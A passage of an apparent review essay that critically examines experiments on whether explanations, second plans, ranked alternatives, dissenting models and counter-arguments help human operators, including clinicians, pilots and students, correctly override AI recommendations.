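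Röber and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the types of explanation, so their comparison does not quite support their conclusion that intervals are superior to the others. Intervals did clearly better than no explanation, while point counterfactuals narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but this is too little to establish that one kind of counterfactual is better than the other.

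The price estimates may also have improved simply because the model was usually more accurate than the participants. Anyone who moved closer to its figure would tend to improve, whether or not they understood the reasons for that figure. People who had seen intervals also chose the AI more often later, which fits this account. Röber and colleagues did not vary the model's accuracy, and they acknowledge that a test of justified trust would have to do so. Their participants may have trusted the model just as readily on houses where its estimates were poor.

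Lee and Chew's participants followed the AI less when they saw counterfactuals, which looked like an improvement because the AI was mostly wrong on the chosen cases. Röber and colleagues' participants followed the AI more when they saw intervals, which also looked like an improvement because that AI was usually better than the people using it. Neither experiment gives strong evidence that people became better at telling which recommendations to reject. Mishra and colleagues found much the same with used-car listings, where richer displays mainly changed how often people followed the advice.

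### A bad reason is not always a wrong answer

An explanation can also prompt people to override advice because they object to how the AI reached it. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga's summary from the University of Texas, describes an experiment by Maria De-Arteaga, Jakob Schoeffer and Niklas Kühl. An AI system predicted from short biographies whether each person was a teacher or a professor. Participants read the biographies and decided whether to override the predictions. Some explanations highlighted words relevant to the job, such as "research" or "schools", while others highlighted gendered words, such as "he" or "she".

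Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the explanation highlighted gender, because they suspected bias. Those overrides were no more accurate than the ones people made when the explanation highlighted relevant words. The explanations marked words in the biography but did not state what change would have altered the prediction, so they were not counterfactual. Still, the study distinguishes changing a decision from improving it more clearly than most of the counterfactual experiments do.

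A later experiment on parole decisions, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), tested explanations of whether the advice was fair. The explanations slightly improved participants' decisions but had no significant effect on automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice too readily. Participants seemed to move towards whichever idea of fairness the explanation used, so the designer may influence decisions by choosing that idea.

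A counterfactual could provoke the same reaction as the highlighted words, and perhaps a stronger one. "If the biography had said 'he' instead of 'she', the system would have predicted professor" shows the effect of gender more directly than a highlighted pronoun does. It would give an employer good grounds to stop using the system, or at least to check its predictions for women as a group. But the woman in the biography may still be a teacher. To decide that, the operator has to go back to what the biography says about her work, because the counterfactual doesn't cover it.

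## Do operators choose better when shown a second plan?

A counterfactual explanation can give an operator a reason to reject advice, but it doesn't offer an alternative. A good second plan can provide one. Much of the research on second plans is set in the military or aviation, where an adviser proposes vehicle assignments or new aircraft routes and an operator approves its choice or picks another.

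### Plan A and plan B

*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) reports the US Army's IMPACT experiment, in which 53 students defended a simulated military base with a team of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended plan A and offered plan B as a back-up. Plan B was better in three of every eight missions, so a student who always approved plan A would have been right 62.5% of the time.

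The displays explained different amounts, following a scheme called situation awareness-based agent transparency. Level 1 covers what the agent intends to do, level 2 covers why, and level 3 covers what is likely to happen if the operator agrees. The simplest display combined levels 1 and 2, and the others added to it.

| Display | What it adds | A hospital version |
|---|---|---|
| Plainest | The plans and the reasoning behind them | "Intensive care, or else the monitored ward. Intensive care can provide a ventilator." |
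| Middle | Predicted outcomes | "The patient will probably need a ventilator by this evening." |
| Fullest | Uncertainty | "An asthma drug may have raised the lactate, so this forecast could be wrong." |

With predicted outcomes and uncertainty added, students accepted plan A more often when it was right and rejected it more often when it was wrong. Their workload did not change significantly. This suggests that they became better at judging the advice, not just more suspicious of it. Because there were only two plans, every correct override also led to the better plan.

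Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) found much the same in an earlier experiment, reported in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*. Operators also saw a top plan and a secondary plan, with eight missions at each of three levels of information. Performance rose with the level of information, but workload and response time did not. The agent was again wrong in three of every eight missions, because of outside information such as the commander's intent or intelligence reports. An operator in those missions is like a doctor who knows that her patient has refused a ventilator. A fuller account of each plan may help such an operator see whether the plan allows for what she knows.

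But every student in the IMPACT experiment saw plan B, whichever display they had. The experiment shows that people choose better between two plans when they know more about them. It can't show whether they would have done worse with plan A alone. Mercado and colleagues' experiment has the same limitation. If most of the benefit came from seeing a second plan, comparing the conditions wouldn't reveal this, because every condition included one.

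The fullest display may also have drawbacks. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017), in *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, report that transparency helped performance, usability and trust, but that showing uncertainty may make a system seem less usable and trustworthy. The most protective designs in Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment were also unpopular.

### More detail, but no more errors caught

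A series of Australian experiments on a similar task is less encouraging about wrong advice. Shayne Loft of the University of Western Australia and colleagues ask participants to choose between two vehicles for a search mission. Each vehicle has a travel time, a fuel cost and a score for how easily others could spot it, and the weight of each measure varies between missions. Conditions on the map, such as a thunderstorm, change some of these values. A program called the Recommender compares the vehicles and labels one plan A and the other plan B. It sometimes leaves out a condition or miscalculates its effect, and may then recommend the worse vehicle.

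In the later experiments of the series, the more detailed display shows a bar chart comparing both vehicles on each measure, along with every adjustment the Recommender has made. Suppose a storm adds 14 minutes to a vehicle's journey and the Recommender has added only 10. The participant can find the error by comparing the 10 on the chart with the 14 on the map. This evidence is nearly as conclusive as the highlighted path that ran through a wall in the maze experiments, but harder to notice.

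One of the first experiments, *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), let participants verify the advice with a calculator but charged them each time they used it. Those with the more transparent display checked less, and their decisions were no more accurate. When more money depended on a decision, participants checked more and rejected more of the wrong advice.

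Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, then varied the Recommender's reliability. Their 193 participants, students and local residents, used a Recommender that gave accurate information and the right plan in either 65% or 90% of missions. Both displays showed the final scores of the two vehicles, and the more detailed one also showed the adjustments. Adding them raised the rate of correct acceptance from 88% to 94%, mostly among people using the less reliable Recommender. To score a correct acceptance, participants also had to say whether the Recommender's information was accurate, so some of the increase may come from spotting faults better rather than from rejecting correct advice less often.

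The extra detail made no clear difference to how often participants rejected wrong advice. Among participants with the detailed display, those using the less reliable Recommender rejected 76% of its wrong recommendations, and those using the more reliable one rejected 65%. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people look less closely at the workings of a system that is usually right. If so, a detailed display is least likely to expose an error when errors are rare, as most organisations would want them to be.

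Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, had 131 students complete 100 missions with each of two displays, one more detailed than the other. Plan A was right in 75% of the missions. With the more detailed display, the students accepted more of the right advice, decided faster and reported a lower workload, but they did not reject more of the wrong advice. They were better at telling right advice from wrong (d′), but also more inclined to agree with the advice.

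An invented example may help reconcile these results, which can look contradictory. Suppose an operator rejects 70% of wrong recommendations and 20% of right ones, and a new display lowers the second rate to 12% without changing the first. Her d′ rises from 1.37 to 1.70 because the two rates are now further apart. Her threshold for overriding, c, also rises, from 0.16 to 0.33. If the adviser is right in 75 of 100 cases, she gets about six more decisions right, all of them cases where she would previously have rejected good advice. The display has reduced her under-reliance but left her over-reliance unchanged.

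The first experiment in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) found only that people were more likely to agree with advice when it came with more detail. With more detail, 73 students accepted 92% of correct advice instead of 88%, but their ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice (d′) did not measurably change.

| Experiment | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Discrimination (d′) |
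|---|---|---|---|
| Gegoff and colleagues | More often, on a strict measure | No clear change | Not calculated |
| Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft | More often | No clear change | Higher |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, first experiment | More often | No clear change | No clear change |

The IMPACT students caught more errors with a fuller display and these participants did not, possibly because the two tasks involved different kinds of error. In the IMPACT studies, outside information could make plan A wrong, and an operator who had that information could look for a plan that fitted it. In the Australian task, the operator has to check the Recommender's arithmetic, and a neat chart may make it look as if it needs no checking. The less detailed displays also differed between the two series, so their levels of "transparency" aren't equivalent. No experiment has tested these explanations against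 each other.

### Letting operators ask for more

People may ignore detail because it is always there. If they had to ask for it, they might use it more carefully, and they could skip it when the mission is easy. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this by letting students choose between the two displays for each mission. In the first experiment, students rated how difficult the mission looked, then chose a display before seeing the advice. In the second, 88 other students began every mission with the plainer display and could click for more detail.

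Students chose the detailed display for 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second. Their choices seemed to depend on difficulty. In the first experiment, the missions for which they wanted more detail had an average difficulty rating of 5.5 out of 10, compared with 3.9 for the others. But having the choice did not improve their use of the advice compared with a fixed display, and in the first experiment it came with a higher reported workload. Similarly, the students with sliders in Kölmel and colleagues' experiment explored more counterfactuals but did not understand the classifier any better.

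Individual students varied widely around these averages. In the second experiment, 21 never asked for the detailed display and 12 asked for it every time. Raising the bonus at stake in the first experiment did not make students ask for more detail or reject more wrong advice, although higher stakes had helped in Loft and colleagues' experiment. Tatasciore and colleagues also note that the fixed detailed display did not improve overall accuracy in these two experiments, unlike in most of their earlier work. More detail did improve accuracy when they combined the results of the whole series. The students in these two experiments may therefore have had little to gain by choosing well, and the idea deserves another test with a display that improves accuracy.

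The scores in a ranked list can also direct attention, and Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft tested a simple version. About half of their students also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, labels they had learned in training meant 90% and 60%. When the Recommender was only somewhat confident, these students took longer and rejected more of its wrong advice, but they also rejected more of its right advice. Over all missions, they did no better than students without labels.

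This result is disappointing. A near tie did prompt the students to take a second look, or at least to decide more slowly, but they seem to have had trouble telling which of the doubtful recommendations were wrong, and the detailed display didn't help. A doctor who sees two placements at 0.52 and 0.48 may do better, because she can examine the patient for facts that the adviser lacks, while the students had only the numbers on the screen.

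### Airports on request

Pilots bring knowledge of their own. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues tested a NASA flight planner that recommends where to land when an aircraft cannot reach its destination. Twelve airline pilots, nearly all with more than 10,000 hours of flying, played a ground operator responsible for six aircraft at once. Each pilot handled 36 diversions under time pressure, across six scenarios.

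The planner always recommended one airport and runway. The plainest display gave only basic facts, such as the runway's length and distance. A second display added the chance of landing successfully at the first attempt, for example 55%. A third also gave reasons, such as the weather on the approach. With any of these displays, pilots could ask the planner to evaluate another airport they had in mind, such as Denver. This comes closer to letting operators name their own foil than a fixed plan B does.

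The researchers also varied the danger. The best available landing had a success probability of between 0.8 and 1 for half of the aircraft, and between 0.4 and 0.65 for the others. For each group, the table shows how often pilots looked into other airports and how many of the 12 pilots accepted every recommendation.

| Display | Explored other airports: low risk | Explored other airports: high risk | Accepted every recommendation: low risk | Accepted every recommendation: high risk |
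|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 74% | 73% | 5 pilots | 5 pilots |
| With success probability | 38% | 76% | 8 pilots | 6 pilots |
| With probability and reasons | 37% | 78% | 7 pilots | 2 pilots |

Without a probability, pilots explored equally often in both situations, apparently because they couldn't tell which aircraft were in trouble. When they could see the probability, they explored half as much when the aircraft was safer and kept exploring when it was in trouble. This is a sensible use of limited time if the planner's probabilities are right. Adding the written reasons hardly changed how much pilots explored.

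The pilots also checked the recommendation less often when the display gave them more information. They opened the weather broadcasts or approach charts behind it in more than 60% of cases with the plainest display, and in 28% to 44% with the others. They checked slightly more often when the risk was high, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Transparency had no statistically significant effect on how often pilots agreed with the planner, although the paper's abstract and conclusion both say that agreement increased. Average acceptance was high throughout, between 73% and 95%, and only the level of risk made a significant difference, with pilots accepting fewer recommendations for high-risk aircraft. For those aircraft, the number of pilots who accepted every recommendation was lowest with the fullest explanation. With 12 pilots, that could easily be chance, but it doesn't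 support the claim that explanations increased agreement. Trust, measured by questionnaire, did rise significantly with transparency.

Pilots explored alternatives much more often than they chose them. For high-risk aircraft, they looked at other airports about three-quarters of the time but accepted the recommendation at least 73% of the time. Sadler and colleagues suggest that the pilots believed the planner's risk estimates but not that it had found the best airport. A simpler explanation may be that almost anyone told that a landing has a 55% chance of success would look for a better option.

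The experiment also cannot show whether the pilots were right to depart from the advice. The recommended runway was always the safest by the planner's own calculation, so by that standard every override was a mistake. But in interviews, the pilots said they also care whether an airport has services for their airline, which was not among the main factors in the calculation. A systematic review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, lists checking, exploring alternatives and agreement as general measures of behaviour, alongside measures of how well people perform. The NASA study measured only behaviour. The planner never recommended a runway that its own model rated worse than another, so by that model's standard the pilots' reduced checking did no harm. It could have done serious harm if the planner had missed a closed runway.

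Several pilots wanted to go through fewer menus to reach the information they needed. To compare a recommended airport with another, they had to open the weather and the charts separately for each. If Vasconcelos and colleagues are right, a display that showed both airports' information side by side should encourage checking, but the NASA study did not test one.

### Five treatments in order of value

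The real experiment closest to the hospital example concerns sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Intensive-care clinicians treat it with antibiotics, intravenous fluids, and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Experts often disagree about how much fluid and vasopressor to give, and when.

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, built their adviser by retraining a well-known model, the AI Clinician, on the records of 18,143 patients. The model sorts patients into 750 states by their vital signs and test results. For each state, it estimates the value of up to 25 treatments, each combining one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. The value reflects how likely patients are to survive after that treatment and whatever follows it. The model recommends the treatment with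 the highest value, but several treatments often have similar values.

Twenty-four clinicians thought aloud as they treated four patients from real records. They treated the first patient without AI. For the second, they saw a recommendation in words, and for the third, they also saw a chart of the five measurements that contributed most to the patient's state. For the fourth, they saw the recommendation with a chart of five treatments ranked by value. The colour of each bar showed how often clinicians had given that treatment to similar patients. For both fluids and vasopressors, the clinicians then chose whether to start or increase the treatment, reduce or stop it, or leave it unchanged.

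On average, the explanations made the AI seem more useful and more reassuring, but the clear gains came from the chart of measurements. Compared with the recommendation in words, clinicians shown the chart rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale and rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher. The ranked treatments produced no statistically clear gain on either rating. Clinicians rated their cases 1.08 points harder with the ranked treatments than without AI. Sivaraman and colleagues think the explanations gave them more to consider.

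Clinicians chose the same combination as the AI about 42% of the time, whichever version of the advice they saw, and 33% of the time without any advice. With 24 decisions per display, that is a difference of only two decisions, ten compared with eight. With so few decisions, the 42% figure has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so the ranked list could have changed agreement considerably without the change being detectable.

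The AI may have influenced clinicians without persuading them. Clinicians who saw no advice chose what most senior doctors favoured 63% of the time, compared with 50% for those who saw advice. Of the 36 decisions that departed from the senior doctors' choice after advice, only six fully matched the AI's. The difference in rates was again not statistically significant, but it led the researchers to look at how individual clinicians had used the advice.

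| Pattern | Clinicians | Use of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | It changed none of their 21 decisions |
| Negotiate | 12 | They took up parts of it in some decisions and left the rest |
| Consider | 3 | They followed it in 3 of 9 decisions and otherwise decided alone |
| Rely | 2 | They accepted at least part of it every time |

The clinicians who negotiated might accept the vasopressor but add fluids, follow the general direction but not the dose, or give fluids at once and save the vasopressor for later. In 14 of their 36 decisions, they agreed with the AI about only one of the two treatments. They also rated the AI as more useful than everyone else did, with an average of 4.6 out of 7 compared with 2.8.

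Negotiation, in which a doctor follows only part of the advice, is hard to classify in a count of overrides. Suppose the adviser recommends fluids and a vasopressor, and a doctor gives only the fluids. She has departed from the advice, but she may well have used it. If she would have given only fluids anyway, the advice did not influence her decision. Researchers can tell which happened only if they know what she intended before she saw the advice, which this experiment did not record separately.

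Taking only the best parts of a recommendation can also produce a worse treatment, because the model scores combinations. A dose of fluid that is good alongside a vasopressor may not be good without it. A ranked list could help by showing the value of the combination the doctor has in mind, but this one showed only five of the 25 possible treatments. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that the list may support negotiation because clinicians can see the trend across doses. Their evidence does not establish this, since they grouped clinicians by their behaviour across all three versions of the advice.

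One clinician who had wanted to restart vasopressors gave fluids instead after seeing the list and noticing that "very few people would have gone back on pressors". Both the AI's ranking and the colour of the bars, which showed other doctors' habits, seem to have changed the clinician's mind. Another clinician distrusted the colours because they showed what other doctors do, which this clinician considered a poor guide to good medicine. The experiment cannot separate the effect of seeing more treatments from the effect of seeing what colleagues do.

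The order of the displays is another difficulty. The researchers shuffled the patients, but every clinician saw the ranked treatments last, after practising with the system and forming opinions about it from earlier advice. One clinician was "rapidly losing faith in Sepsis AI" because it recommended a vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure wasn't low. A clinician who felt that way by the fourth patient might dismiss a list that would have interested her at the first. The fixed order kept clinicians from starting with the most complicated chart, but it makes the effect of the list hard to separate from the effect of experience.

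Above all, nobody knows which treatments were right. The researchers chose moments when the AI recommended something different from what most clinicians had done, and no one can rerun a patient's illness to see which choice was better. A rise in agreement with the AI would therefore not have shown whether clinicians were choosing better or worse. The study describes well how clinicians use a list of alternatives, but it cannot show whether their overrides were productive.

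The clinicians also wanted options that the screen did not offer. Eleven said they would gather more information at the bedside, for instance by raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help. Others found the options unrealistic. The third of the five fluid levels was 75 millilitres over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her". A list of alternatives drawn from a model's own categories may leave out what an expert would do next, although a doctor in a real hospital could still do it.

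### What experts add, and the missing comparison

Unlike a student choosing between two vehicles, the pilots and clinicians had experience to weigh against the advice and cared about things that the adviser did not measure. The clinicians could also accept half a recommendation, and did so when half of it seemed right. Experience alone did not predict who would use the alternatives. Both of the clinicians who relied on the AI throughout were senior doctors, and two of the seven who ignored it were not senior.

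The studies with experts did not include advice that researchers could identify as wrong. Most of the experiments that did, and could therefore measure how well people tell right advice from wrong, used students. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft include the NASA study among the expert studies that they say have generally found better performance with more transparency. However, that study measured trust, checking and agreement, none of which shows that the pilots landed their aircraft more safely.

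None of the experiments isolates the effect of showing a second plan. The IMPACT students always had plan B, the Australian participants always had both vehicles, and the NASA pilots could always ask about another airport. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues removed the recommendation from the vehicle task, but a test of the second plan would need to keep the recommendation and remove the alternative. The sepsis study comes closest, because clinicians saw advice first without a list of treatments and later with one, but the study also changed the order and the information about colleagues.

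A clean test of a second option with experts would have to be much larger than the studies with experts so far. The NASA and sepsis studies had 36 experts between them. Suppose doctors reject 40% of wrong advice when they see only the recommendation, and a second option would raise this to 50%. By the usual formula, researchers would need about 385 decisions on wrong advice with each display to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If each doctor judged 20 cases and the adviser was wrong in five of them, the test would need 77 doctors per display, or 154 in all, and somewhat more if some doctors are much better than others at spotting errors.

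## Does making the case against the advice help?

A second plan gives the operator another option, but the reasons on her screen usually favour the first. Language models can now write a case for or against any recommendation in seconds. It helps to know how reading only the case for intensive care affects a doctor before judging whether she would gain from also reading the case against it.

### Reasons on one side only

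*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with MIT Solve, an organisation that funds social ventures and holds yearly competitions. In the experiment, 228 evaluators made 3,002 screening decisions on 48 competition entries. For some decisions they had no AI help, and for others they saw a recommendation from GPT-4, either alone or with a written rationale.

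Evaluators with AI advice were 19% more likely to decide as the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejecting an entry. Advice improved screening whether it was a recommendation alone or a recommendation with a rationale. Adding the rationale made evaluators follow the AI more often but did not improve their decisions further.

These figures don't count productive overrides, but they give some reason to worry that the rationales reduced them. The advice was good enough to improve on unaided screening, so following it more often should have improved the results further. It didn't, perhaps because the rationales also led people to drop correct objections. Lane and colleagues found signs that rationales may lead evaluators to reject more of the unconventional entries with high potential. An organisation could easily miss such mistakes, because an entry that fails the first screening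 goes no further.

An earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, found that the rationales made no significant difference on factual criteria. On criteria that called for personal judgement, evaluators followed explained recommendations 12 percentage points more often than unexplained ones, and the 72 experts responded in much the same way as the other 156 evaluators. When the AI recommended failing an entry on factual grounds, evaluators who clicked more were more likely to override it, particularly if they had a rationale to examine. They may have been checking the reasons critically, or they may already have disagreed and been looking for support.

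More restrained explanations did not make people more accurate in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026). The 320 online participants predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. They saw GPT-4o's prediction alone or with a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The researchers expected accuracy to fall as the explanations became more persuasive, but it was about the same with all four displays.

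The explanations did change how often people followed the AI. The increase was clearest with the neutral wording and smaller with the extreme wording, which participants may not have found convincing. In an exploratory analysis, people followed wrong predictions more often as well as right ones, and in some conditions the increase was larger for the wrong ones. So a hospital couldn't solve the problem just by toning down the language. (GPT-4o is an old model by now, but Marusich and colleagues compared its explanations with those of newer models and did not expect the results to differ much.)

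In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues measured the same trade-off in medicine. They gave 257 medical students in China 15 cases each. The students divided 100 percentage points among five diagnoses, saw advice from ChatGPT-4o, and divided the points again. When the AI was right, a written explanation raised the probability students assigned to the correct diagnosis from 87.4% to 93.7%. When it was wrong, the explanation lowered that probability from 14.3% to 9.4%. (Other parts of the paper give the gain as 4.3 or 6.0 points and the loss as 4.6 or 4.4.) Because the AI was right about 73% of the time, students gained about three points on average.

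That average does not show the effect on students whose overrides would have been productive because they had favoured the correct diagnosis before the AI recommended a wrong one. These students had initially given the correct diagnosis an average of 79.9%. Advice alone cut this to 35.7%, and advice with an explanation cut it to 21.3%, so the explanation further weakened a justified disagreement.

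Khanna and colleagues also calculated how accurate the AI would have to be to justify the way students changed their minds. Explanations raised this implied accuracy from 84% to 88% when the advice was right, and from 76% to 79% when it was wrong. In both cases students treated the AI as more reliable than it was. In signal detection terms, the explanations seem mainly to have raised the threshold for overriding the AI, and to have done little to help students tell right advice from wrong.

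Half of the students saw probabilities for several diagnoses, in effect a ranked list, instead of a single answer. Without an explanation, students who saw the list put 18.2% on the correct diagnosis when the AI was wrong, compared with 10.4% for those who saw a single answer. When the AI was right, they did about three points worse. At the AI's actual accuracy, the gain and the loss almost cancel out. Adding one-sided reasons to the list lowered the 18.2% to 11.6%, removing most of the list's benefit when the AI was wrong.

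### Reasons for the two likeliest answers

An obvious remedy is to give reasons for the second-ranked option too. Several experiments have tried something similar, all with real people acting as the operators. In some, the researchers simulated the adviser so that they could control its mistakes.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited online workers, about 100 for each display, for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were mostly positive, judging the same of book reviews, and answering four-option logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions, which was close to people's accuracy when working alone. Earlier studies had mostly used an AI that was much better than its users, so people could do well just by following it.

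Every AI display gave a recommendation and a confidence score. One version also gave reasons for the recommended answer, either by highlighting words in a review or by making a short argument for an LSAT option. Another gave reasons for the two most likely answers. If a review started positively and ended in disappointment, the one-sided version might highlight only the start, while the two-sided version would also highlight the ending in a different colour.

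Accuracy on all three tasks was about the same whether people saw reasons for one answer or for two. Neither version improved accuracy significantly over showing only the AI's recommendation and confidence score. A pilot in which 150 people judged beer reviews suggests why. Reasons for one answer helped a little when the AI was right and did harm when it was wrong. With reasons for two answers, people were misled less by wrong advice but also gained less from right advice.

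Bansal and colleagues then tried giving the second set of reasons only when the AI's confidence was below its median of about 89%. This less confident half included 7 of the 8 wrong recommendations in each set of 50 reviews. People agreed with the AI less often on those reviews than when they saw one-sided reasons. But 18 of the 25 recommendations in that half were right, so anyone who became equally suspicious of all 25 would lose more than they gained. Overall accuracy didn't improve, even when one of the researchers wrote or selected the reasons by hand.

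Guo and colleagues reanalysed the LSAT answers with the method that separates following advice too often from following it in the wrong cases. People followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of the avoidable loss came from following it on the wrong questions, and no type of explanation significantly reduced that loss. An opposing argument that only made people follow the AI less often would therefore have barely improved their performance.

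### A second model that disagrees

Those experiments presented the reasons for both answers as coming from one adviser. *Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023) added a second model that had reached the opposite conclusion. Its 178 participants read 20 hotel reviews and decided which were genuine and which were written by people who had seen only the hotel's name and website. The first model judged each review and, for most participants, highlighted the words that supported its verdict. One group then read that another model disagreed, and saw the words that supported the opposite verdict.

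This group followed wrong advice significantly less often than people who saw only the first model's supporting words, and less often than people who saw words for both verdicts from the first model alone. Open disagreement therefore seems to reduce reliance on wrong advice more than a balanced list of evidence does. Someone who reads two verdicts learns that the question is in doubt, which the highlighted words may not make clear.

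The effect on right advice is less encouraging. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and Reingold and colleagues take this as a sign that people did not become too suspicious. But the task had only two possible answers, and the first model was wrong on 8 of the 20 reviews. If one group rejects one more of those 8 verdicts on average and still gets the same total score, it must also reject one more of the 12 right ones. Unchanged accuracy therefore means that the extra rejections lost about as many right answers as they gained. There may have been a small net gain or loss, which an experiment with about 45 people per group could easily miss.

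The researchers used only reviews on which their two models disagreed. These made up just 10% of their test data, so most advice would normally have no accompanying dissent. Reingold and colleagues describe ways of producing a dissent, such as adding a review with the opposite label to a small training set and training a new model on it. With 320 training reviews, the new model predicted the opposite label 91% of the time and was still about 84% accurate overall.

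This makes dissent available for almost any case, but also less informative. When two independently trained models disagree, the operator has some reason to think the case is difficult. If software can produce a dissenting model for nearly every review, she learns very little about a particular case from the existence of one.

### Objecting only when trust is high

Another approach is to decide when to object based on the operator instead of the case. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave people reasons to doubt the advice only when they trusted the adviser highly. Lay participants answered science questions with two options, and doctors chose among four diagnoses, with 30 lay participants or 20 doctors in each condition. Each participant worked through 30 problems, deciding once alone and again after seeing the advice. They then learned the right answer and rated their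 trust in the adviser from 0 to 10. The adviser was simulated in all but the last experiment.

Without any intervention, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust in it was high and 8% when it was lower. In the main test, when a doctor rated their trust at 9 or 10, the next recommendation came with a counter-explanation written by GPT-4o. In one case, the recommended diagnosis was still acute laryngitis, but the counter-explanation included the point that pain in the right tonsil might suggest a more localised infection.

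On these high-trust decisions, people with counter-explanations over-relied on the advice 10% to 23% less than people without them, depending on the task and the adviser. Over-reliance and under-reliance combined fell by 19% to 36%, and accuracy rose by 8% to 20%. The larger fall in the combined figure suggests that people also rejected less of the correct advice, even though they had just read an argument against it.

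This suggests that the objections may have worked by making people stop and think rather than by persuading them. In a separate experiment, Srinivasan and Thomason asked high-trust participants to consider the advice carefully and made them wait ten seconds before deciding. This also reduced over-reliance, even though participants saw no opposing argument.

Counter-explanations worked less well when they accompanied every recommendation. In that case, lay participants with an overconfident adviser made worse high-trust decisions than with no counter-explanations. People may stop examining an objection that always appears.

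These results are based on small numbers. The main analysis pools decisions across people because, in most conditions, fewer than ten participants had enough high-trust disagreements with the adviser to be scored individually. The groups' high-trust decisions may also not be comparable, since the counter-explanations could have changed who kept trusting the adviser. However, the approach also worked when the adviser was a real language model, Llama 3.1, with over-reliance on high-trust decisions at 42.4% with the trust-based explanations and 56.4% without them.

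A hospital using this design would have to know how much each doctor trusts the adviser at each moment. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from people's previous decisions and results, but their best method for detecting high trust had an F1 score of only about 0.5. The hospital could instead ask doctors about their trust after every case. Participants in the study found out immediately whether the advice had been right, while a doctor may wait days to learn whether a patient needed intensive care, or never find out. The design also withholds objections from doctors with moderate trust, which would be hard to defend if one of those objections was correct.

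### Learning from a likely mistake

Buçinca and colleagues designed contrastive explanations for exercise recommendations to address a mistake the operator is likely to make. Suppose Natalie, who is 62, wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The operator reads that many people would choose resistance training for her, but that the AI recommends pilates because it does more for flexibility. This is a case against the operator's probable choice, so it defends the advice, which may be another reason it did not reduce over-reliance.

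People who saw these explanations got 56% of their assisted decisions right, compared with 58% for people who saw one-sided reasons, and both groups followed 58% of the wrong recommendations. With results this close, the two groups are unlikely to have differed much when the advice was right. Judging by the averages across all the AI displays, people chose correctly in about 73% of cases when the AI was right and in 14% when it was wrong. People without AI chose correctly in 29% of the cases where the AI was wrong.

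The benefit appeared once participants no longer had the AI's help. All 628 participants answered five questions unaided before the assisted part and five more after it. On the second test, adjusted for the first, people who had seen the contrastive explanations scored 47%, those who had seen one-sided reasons scored 39%, and those who had never had AI help scored 32%. The difference between 47% and 39% is less than half a question out of five, and the researchers measured it straight away. If the learning lasts, it could support later overrides, because an operator who knows more about exercise is better placed to notice a bad recommendation, but the experiment did not test this.

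People who saw the contrastive explanations before deciding also reported more autonomy than people who saw one-sided reasons, and about as much as people with no AI. Yet they accepted just as much wrong advice as the people who saw one-sided reasons. An organisation that asked its staff whether they felt in control could therefore get reassuring answers without learning whether they could effectively override the AI.

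### Questions instead of arguments

In 2022, Cornelissen and colleagues proposed a different kind of challenge, which they called a "reflection machine". It asks operators questions about their own decisions and is meant to keep them actively involved, and so in control. If a doctor chose the monitored ward, for instance, the software might ask what reading would make her choose intensive care instead, and she would have to work out the answer herself.

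The researchers built a prototype for medical and legal decisions and showed that it could generate reasonable questions with very little specialist knowledge. They tested only feasibility and left the effect on people's decisions to later research. The ten-second pause in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment is only loosely similar, since people were asked to reflect but not on anything in particular.

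Questions avoid one danger of written arguments because they don't give the operator a ready-made conclusion. But a doctor who has correctly overridden the advice would also have to justify her decision, and if she is tired or junior, a pointed question may be enough to make her go back to the recommendation. A fair test would count the correct overrides that people abandon as well as the mistakes they fix.

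### When the advice is right

A fluent argument against correct advice could be just as convincing as one against incorrect advice. The table compares the effect of each display when the advice was correct and when it was incorrect. It leaves out the study by Lane and colleagues because the main results do not separate the two cases.

| Study | Display, and what it is compared with | When the advice was wrong | When the advice was right | Overall accuracy |
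|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna and colleagues | Reasons for the advice, against none | More harm | More benefit | About 3 points higher |
| Marusich and colleagues | Reasons for the advice, against none | Followed more | Followed more | No clear change |
| Bansal and colleagues, pilot | Reasons for two answers, against reasons for one | Less harm | Less benefit | No clear change |
| Reingold and colleagues | A dissenting model, against reasons for the advice | Followed less | Probably followed less | No clear change |
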